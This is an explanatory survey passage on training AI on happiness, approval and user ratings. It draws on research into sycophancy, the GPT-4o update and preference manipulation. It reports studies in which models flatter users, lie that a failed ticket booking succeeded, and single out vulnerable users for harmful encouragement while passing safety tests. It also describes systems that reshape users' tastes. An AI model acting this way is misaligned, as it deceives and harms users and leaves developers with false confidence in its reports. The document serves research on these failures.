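*The Pointers Problem Distilled*, a later summary of these ideas, warns that a machine guided only by people's rankings would optimize their estimates of what they value. Suppose one plan leaves people at 6 and looks like a 6, while another leaves them at 2 but looks like a 9. People would rank the second plan higher because, like sensors, they can respond only to how the plans look. The summary lists the inner experience of happiness as data that is impossible to acquire. Experience is private, but other people can gather useful evidence about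 it. For example, an observer's estimates of colonoscopy patients' pain predicted the patients' own later ratings quite well. Such evidence becomes unreliable mainly when a machine is powerful enough to change it.

Abram Demski raised a more basic doubt in his 2020 essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, arguing that rational choice does not require utility to be a function of the complete physical state of the universe. Designers often assume that it does, which means a goal about happiness has to be calculable from an arrangement of particles. Suppose someone wants a button to be pressed, no matter when. Until somebody presses it, no finite record of events determines whether the wish will come true, but the person can still judge which actions make it more likely.

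Demski prefers a version of decision theory due to Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which gives values directly to propositions. If a proposition A can be true in two ways, B or C, which exclude each other, its value must be their average, weighted by probability:

V(A) = [P(B)V(B) + P(C)V(C)] / [P(B) + P(C)].

Suppose the father gives "my daughter is happy and lives abroad" a probability of 0.3 and a value of 8, and "my daughter is happy and lives nearby" a probability of 0.1 and a value of 12. "My daughter is happy" then has a value of (0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 12)/0.4, or 9, which he can calculate without describing her brain. If he later studies neuroscience, he can add propositions about neurons and make their values consistent with the others, without first translating everything he cares about into physics.

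This makes an ontological crisis less of a threat to an agent that already has the right propositions. But the machine still has to determine which of its propositions means that the daughter is happy. The averaging rule can't settle this, because it holds equally for a proposition that means she looks happy.

### Happiness as the gap between reward and expectation

Mayank Daswani and Jan Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked instead what it would mean for a learning agent itself to be happy. They set aside whether such an agent feels anything. Total reward seemed to them a poor definition, because adding the same constant to every reward changes the total but leaves every decision as it was. They defined happiness as the gap between what the agent gets and what it expected, so that its happiness at time t is

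rₜ + γV(hₜ) − V(hₜ₋₁),

where rₜ is the reward, V is the agent's estimate of all future reward after a given history, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Engineers call this gap the temporal difference error, and many learning programs use it to correct their estimates.

Suppose an agent expects a reward of 5 at every step, and γ is 0.5. Its estimate of future reward is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, or 10. When the next 5 arrives, happiness is 5 + 0.5 × 10 − 10 = 0. If the reward unexpectedly and permanently rises to 8, the estimate rises to 16, and happiness at that step is 8 + 0.5 × 16 − 10 = 6. Of this, 3 is the extra reward, which Daswani and Leike call payout, and the other 3 is good news about later rewards. At the next step, happiness is 8 + 0.5 × 16 − 16 = 0.

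The two parts can conflict. In one example, an airline passenger gets a free drink, a positive payout, just as she hears the terrible news that the engines have failed. In another, a volunteer in a drug trial feels intense pleasure after an injection and so learns that she has received the harmful drug, not the placebo.

Daswani and Leike prove that an agent with accurate expectations has an expected happiness of zero, however large its rewards are. This matches the news component of human happiness in Kimball and Willis's model, but without a baseline mood. They also tested their definition on data from 18,420 people who played a gambling game on their phones and reported how happy they felt. Its average correlation with reported happiness was 0.56, compared with 0.59 for a model that just added up the rewards. They called the result inconclusive because the expected reward was close to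 zero, so the two models made similar predictions.

Would an agent that maximized this kind of happiness behave like one that maximized reward? If the function V never changes and its values stay within limits, it would. Writing d₁, d₂ and so on for happiness at each step, and adding with the same discount, the estimates cancel in pairs and leave

d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + … = (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) − V(h₀).

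The last term is fixed before the agent acts, so both goals favour the same plans unless the agent can change its expectations. An agent that gets a reward of 5 at every step, and expects 5, has a happiness of 0. An agent that gets only 3, but keeps resetting its estimates to 0, has a happiness of 3 at every step. A reward maximizer would choose the first situation, and a happiness maximizer the second.

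Low expectations do not always make an agent happier. Daswani and Leike describe an agent that can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to move to a place that gives a reward of 2 at every step. A pessimistic agent never moves, so its happiness stays at zero. A slightly optimistic one is unhappy for one step, then happy until its expectations catch up with its rewards.

The definition would be a poor target for a machine that served people, because it would give the machine a reason to spread false bad news, unlike Kőszegi's doctor, who had a reason to encourage false hope. Suppose a person expects 5 every day, with γ still 0.5, and the machine falsely announces that the daily amount will fall to 3. The estimate drops from 10 to 6, so the day's happiness is 5 + 0.5 × 6 − 10 = −2. The next day the person gets 5 and learns that the alarm was false, so happiness is 5 +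 0.5 × 10 − 6 = 4. A machine that counts all days equally gains 2 from every such false alarm, though the person's life is no better.

Later researchers treated the idea as one option among several. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, covers models based on temporal differences alongside models based on expected value, average reward or changes in reward. It also describes an extension that derives hope and fear from the temporal differences an agent predicts when it simulates what may happen next.

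### More than happiness

Some critics thought happiness would be the wrong goal even if a machine could measure it perfectly. In the 2006 debate, Robin Lee Powell objected that Hibbard's machine could leave people's pleasure centres switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered that he wanted long-term life satisfaction, which people recognize in those who have love, friends and meaningful work, but not in someone under permanent stimulation. Powell was not persuaded. He wrote that he would not do this to people because he cared about what they said they wanted, whereas the machine's only goal was to make them happy.

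Yudkowsky makes a similar claim about his own values in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. He cares whether people reach a good state of mind through their own efforts, and he would think less of a future in which someone secretly manipulated them, even if they never found out. His separate argument about smiling faces concerns how a machine could learn what happiness is.

Expected utility theory can represent such values, because an outcome can include how people came to be happy. Suppose a person gives a utility of 8 to "happiness 7, by my own efforts" and 5 to "happiness 9, through secret manipulation". A machine that maximized happiness would choose the manipulation against the person's preference. Someone who thinks that only experience matters could reply that people dislike manipulation because in ordinary life it usually ends badly for them. That may explain part of the reaction,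 but Loewenstein and Ubel's patients also seemed to want things that would not affect their moods.

*Complexity of Value* cites the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, which includes happiness along with life, health and knowledge. Hibbard remained open to giving machines other motives, but thought that concern for other people's happiness was behind most human morality. If Frankena's list is closer to the truth, designers would have to find every item in the machine's model and decide how much each should count. Or they could let the people concerned do the weighing and reward the machine when those people approve, which is roughly what AI developers went on to do.

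## Training AI on approval and satisfaction (2021 to 2026)

Companies that build AI assistants now train them partly on human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company does this for ChatGPT. A language model first learns from a large body of text, then from examples of good answers. Next, it writes its own answers to many prompts. Reward signals score these answers on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Training then makes the high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

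### What a rating measures

People can't score every answer, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments and train a second program, the reward model, to predict the rest. Often a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn such choices into numbers, developers assume that people tend to choose what they value more, but sometimes slip. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version of this assumption, in which the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its utility. If two answers have rewards a and b, the probability that a rater picks the first is

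eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ).

If raters pick the first answer 73% of the time, the difference between the two rewards, a − b, is 1. If they pick it 88% of the time, the difference is 2. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the difference unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary, as in expected utility theory.

But von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the spacing from the risks people would accept, while in a reward model it comes from how consistently people choose. Suppose 95% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and 60% prefer a frank answer about a medical symptom to a soothing one. The differences in reward are 2.9 and 0.4, so avoiding the spelling mistake counts about seven times as much as being frank. Edgeworth's just noticeable steps had a similar weakness, because a difference can be easy to notice without mattering much.

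The 60% is also ambiguous. Everyone might slightly prefer the frank answer, or six people in ten might strongly want it while the other four strongly dislike it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that pooling different people's choices in this way amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule uses how each person ranks the options and ignores how strongly they feel.

Raters usually judge qualities such as how well a response follows the instructions, rather than report their own happiness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment. A user who clicks a thumbs-up is closer to reporting satisfaction, but only with one answer at one moment. The click can't reflect what the user finds out the next day, or how the advice affects the user's family.

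### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

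Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 6 and a flattering one 4, while users' clicks give them 5 and 8. If clicks make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 5.8 to 4.8. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 6 to 5.5. The two answers tie when clicks make up 40%, and a developer who adds several small signals, each of which looks useful by itself, may pass that point without noticing.

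In OpenAI's tests before the release, the model did well on sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company followed the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The users' reactions were a weak test because training had just made the model better at winning users' approval. OpenAI's account is an early self-assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

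Flattery extends beyond that update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers had been judged at fault by other forum members. The models told these writers that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

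In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In half of the conditions, the chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and in the other half it did not. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

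The experiment measured people's intentions after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether those who meant to apologize were happier for it. The comparison was with a chatbot that withheld its endorsement, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have thought without talking to a chatbot. But anyone who used the ratings to choose between the two chatbots would have picked the one that left people less willing to make peace.

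### Training directly on users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models only on the reactions of users, who were played by other language models. In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see this. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was saying that the booking had succeeded or suggesting that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal and who rewarded it for agreeing.

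Most people would not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with a population in which only 2% did. The assistant learned to recognize these users from what they revealed about themselves, and behaved well with everyone else. This behaviour can earn the highest average rating. Suppose 98% of users rate honest advice 8 and harmful encouragement 3, while the other 2% rate honest advice 4 and encouragement 9. Honest advice for everyone averages 7.92, encouragement for everyone averages 3.12, and encouraging only the vulnerable users averages 8.02. Training favours even small gains like this one, and a developer who tested the assistant on typical users would see nothing wrong.

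Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the originals. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings is unrealistic. The study shows that ordinary training methods can produce models that find and exploit users like these, if they exist.

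Companies can also watch what people do instead of asking their opinion. Social media companies rank posts partly by engagement, such as clicks and replies. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a list of the newest posts. The ranking showed people more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected. Like the commuters and medical students in earlier research, they acted in ways that did not match what they said they would enjoy.

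Milli and colleagues then tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have given people more posts that agreed with their existing views. Whether that is a fault depends on what the ranking is for, since a user might be satisfied with a feed that never contradicts them.

### Trials of chatbots and well-being

A person can approve of every answer and still be no better off for using a chatbot, so researchers have begun to measure well-being over weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke, and what they talked about. People who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and became more dependent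 on it, even after accounting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better than not using one.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of a language model to produce five versions of a chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. 2,028 British adults each talked to a randomly chosen version every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones.

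Attachment followed a different course. People with the warm versions were sadder each week when the conversations ended, and this difference grew during the month. In 23% of all participants, attachment to the chatbot rose while enjoyment of it fell. Psychologists call these wanting and liking, which correspond roughly to decision utility and experienced utility. After a month, people's emotional and social health was about the same with a warm version as with a cold one, so neither brought a lasting benefit. A developer who collected ratings after one conversation would overestimate how much people would later like a warm chatbot, and one who counted return visits might mistake attachment for enjoyment.

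A chatbot with a different purpose may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of Flourish, an app that encourages students to take steps such as expressing gratitude to others. Over the semester, students who had the app became less lonely faster than students who did not, and felt a stronger sense of belonging, but both effects were very small.

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, are at the other extreme. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of one such service, Character.AI, twice about a year apart. They found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The study is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because users chose for themselves whether to use the service, and only 439 of the original 1,182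 answered the second survey.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the assistants' websites. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and about a fifth had never used it socially. Those who gave them up for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who gave them up for one day, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. They spent no more or less time working. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial ended.

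Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked the chatbot. A chatbot that supplies a good recipe deserves a good rating, but the rating doesn't reflect the phone call the user would otherwise have made to a parent.

The trial is limited because participants knew which group they were in, all of them had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and more of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%). Giving up AI also had no significant effect on participants' moods or their wider psychological well-being. Developers would have found a small harm if they measured loneliness but no effect if they measured mood, and the trial can't show which is the right measure.

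### When the system can change what people want

The systems discussed so far learned to meet or exploit people's standards, which stayed the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change those standards. In its model, a person's state of mind determines how good each event seems to them, and the system's actions can change that state of mind. An action can therefore have several values at once, one for each state of mind the person might be in.

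Suppose a music service can leave someone alone, serve their present tastes, or reshape those tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy:

| Plan | Value by present standards | Value by later standards |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 4 | 4 |
| Serve present tastes | 5 | 5 |
| Reshape tastes | 1 | 9 |

The later standards are those the person would hold after the reshaping. The service should serve the person if we use the present standards and reshape them if we use the later ones. Averaging the two columns gives 5 for both plans, but this tie depends on the scales we chose. If we measure the later standards in units half the size, the averages become 7.5 for serving and 9.5 for reshaping. Comparing a person's present and later selves is as hard as comparing Ann with Bob.

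The table already records everything the person wants, so adding more numbers cannot resolve the difficulty. Most people would side with the present self if the service is turning a music lover into a fan of whatever is cheapest to supply, but with the later self if a teacher brings a bored pupil to love mathematics, even though the table might be exactly the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues likewise show that the same mathematical structure can describe both influence that seems sinister and influence that seems welcome.

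Current training methods apply one of the standards by default, without anyone having decided which to use. A system that adds up people's reactions as they occur uses whatever standard each person has at the time. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy video, which scores −100, but from then on he values each one at +100. The system's total is zero after two videos, and from the third onwards it is higher than that of a system that shows him none.

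A system that learns what Bob wants at the start and sticks to it will protect him if he starts out sensible. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will work to keep him one and draw him back if he begins to doubt. Serving someone's original wants can even make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Derek Parfit's, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would urge him into poetry and keep him there.

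Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule, under which the system may follow a plan only if it scores at least as high as leaving the person alone by every standard the person might come to hold. In the table, the rule permits serving (5 is more than 4 in both columns) and forbids reshaping (1 is less than 4). But when standards differ sharply, no plan satisfies all of them, and in Bob's case the system may do nothing. The rule would probably also stop a teacher from helping a pupil who resents the lessons. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either rewards some questionable influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

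Their examples are deliberately simple, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that such influence is real. Using a warm chatbot for a month, rather than a cold one, raised people's interest in having an AI companion in future by about 6 points out of 100, while a single conversation made no difference. If a developer then asked those people what kind of AI they wanted, their answers would partly reflect the AI they had already used. As *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues, a developer who checks only whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences cannot tell whether it respects those preferences or has shaped them.

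### Proxies with limits

The simplest response is to keep a measurable proxy, such as ratings, but limit how far a system may go to raise it. One way is to cap the ratings, though a cap removes the incentive to flatter only when a frank answer would already reach it. Suppose any rating above 7 counts as 7. If a frank answer would get 7 and a flattering one 9, both count as 7, so training doesn't favour the flattering one. If the frank answer would get only 5, training still favours flattery.

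Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single numerical reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework. In these tasks, people generally know how to weigh price against quality or speed against comfort, and a mistake in the reward does limited damage. They object to using such a reward for an assistant that helps with every part of a person's life, because people's willingness to trade one value for another in a shop doesn't carry over to a choice between a career and a family.

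Developers can also use another AI model to remove conversations that look harmful from the training data. When Williams and colleagues tried this, it often helped. In the booking experiment, it stopped the assistant from lying about the ticket, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. Mixing in large amounts of standard safety training did little to reduce harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence.

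Limiting how far ahead a system plans has mixed effects too. Bob's system gains from converting him only if it looks at least three steps ahead, so a system that plans less far ahead would not try to. But such a system will also choose misleading headlines that attract a click today and destroy the reader's trust by next month. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

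### Later and better-informed reports

Asking people later captures some of what an immediate rating misses. The traveller who gave five stars for a ticket that didn't exist will know by the day of the flight. People who rated a warm chatbot after a month would take its fading charm into account. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

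Carroll and colleagues think that this could make influence worse. The usual argument for later reports is that people's judgment improves with time and experience, but this holds only if the system has not interfered with that judgment. If only the final verdict counts, the system can ignore every earlier objection as long as the person ends up content. In the table, the reshaped listener sincerely gives the service a 9. Later reports also depend on memory, and the cold-water experiment showed that people can remember the more painful of two experiences more favourably.

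A more demanding approach is to estimate what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder. This deals with flattery and false bookings, because an informed person would not reward them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard it as a partial solution. When someone changes their mind because they learned a fact, the new preference is better informed than the old one. But people's preferences also change when they drift, when people deliberately cultivate new tastes, or when they lower their hopes to fit harsh circumstances. In such cases the old and new preferences may be equally well informed, and more information won't show which one to follow.

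### Uncertainty about what people want

Another approach, associated with the computer scientists Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, is to build a system that treats people's preferences as unknown and their words and actions as evidence about them. Such a system has a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that a user wants it to decline a party invitation. Declining is worth 10 if the assistant is right and −20 if it is wrong, so declining without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Asking first subtracts 1 because it bothers the user, but the assistant then declines only if the user agrees, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

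This addresses the danger of pursuing a proxy too confidently, and the reason for caution comes from expected utility theory itself. But the protection works only if the assistant is as uncertain as it should be. If it is 99% sure, acting at once is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 8.9, so an assistant that is wrongly sure will act without asking.

The assistant also has to know how behaviour relates to preference, because it must decide which of a person's choices were mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observed behaviour can't settle this, even when combined with a rule favouring simple explanations. The same behaviour fits a person who pursues their goals imperfectly and a person who is trying to frustrate those same goals. People do manage to understand one another in practice, and researchers can add assumptions about human psychology, but the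 preferences they infer then depend heavily on those assumptions.

Uncertainty helps least when preferences change. An assistant that knew everything in the music listener's table would have no uncertainty left, but it would still need to know whose standard to use. An uncertain assistant could even reduce its uncertainty by making the listener's tastes simpler and easier to predict, unless its goal gave it a reason not to.

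### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training each AI system to meet standards that suit its role, like those people expect of a doctor or a teacher, instead of making preferences the target. They suggest that a general assistant should not presume to know what someone wants, should help with hard choices without making them for the user, and should let people's values develop without manipulation. It should also refuse to harm others on a user's behalf. The assistant would still have to learn what each user prefers, but satisfying those preferences would not be its only purpose.

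They argue that developers already do something like this but describe it incorrectly. When raters judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, they apply standards for an assistant, and their choices are evidence about those standards. On this view, it matters less that ratings measure happiness poorly, because they were never meant to measure it.

This approach addresses the problem of influence more directly than the others. A rule against manipulation forbids the music service from secretly changing the listener's tastes, even if the listener would be pleased afterwards. But someone still has to decide which influence counts as manipulation. A teacher and a propagandist both change what people value, and Carroll and colleagues, one of whom is also a co-author of Zhi-Xuan's, found no formula that distinguishes the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the people a system affects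 to negotiate the details.

Some AI researchers have appealed to Harsanyi's theorem to justify combining people's views by adding up everyone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the answers developers collect often aren't about welfare. For example, most users might say that they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but that it would be wrong to provide one. For judgments about harm, they suggest giving more weight to the people most likely to suffer it, who may also know most about it. A defender of expected utility can answer that this still weights people's interests, and that an assistant will also need weights whenever honesty conflicts with kindness. Norms may be easier to agree on than a scale of happiness, but following them still requires trade-offs.

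Publishing norms does not ensure that a model follows them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery when the company released the GPT-4o update. But the company's checks before release included no test for flattery, and one of its reward signals encouraged it. OpenAI has since said that it will add such a test, and that it will hold back a model whose behaviour seems wrong to its testers even if users like it. These tests can catch an assistant that breaks the rules of its role. But the participants who became less lonely without ChatGPT had mostly been using it for legitimate help with everyday tasks, so an assistant might follow all of Zhi-Xuan's norms and still leave people with fewer reasons to talk to each other.
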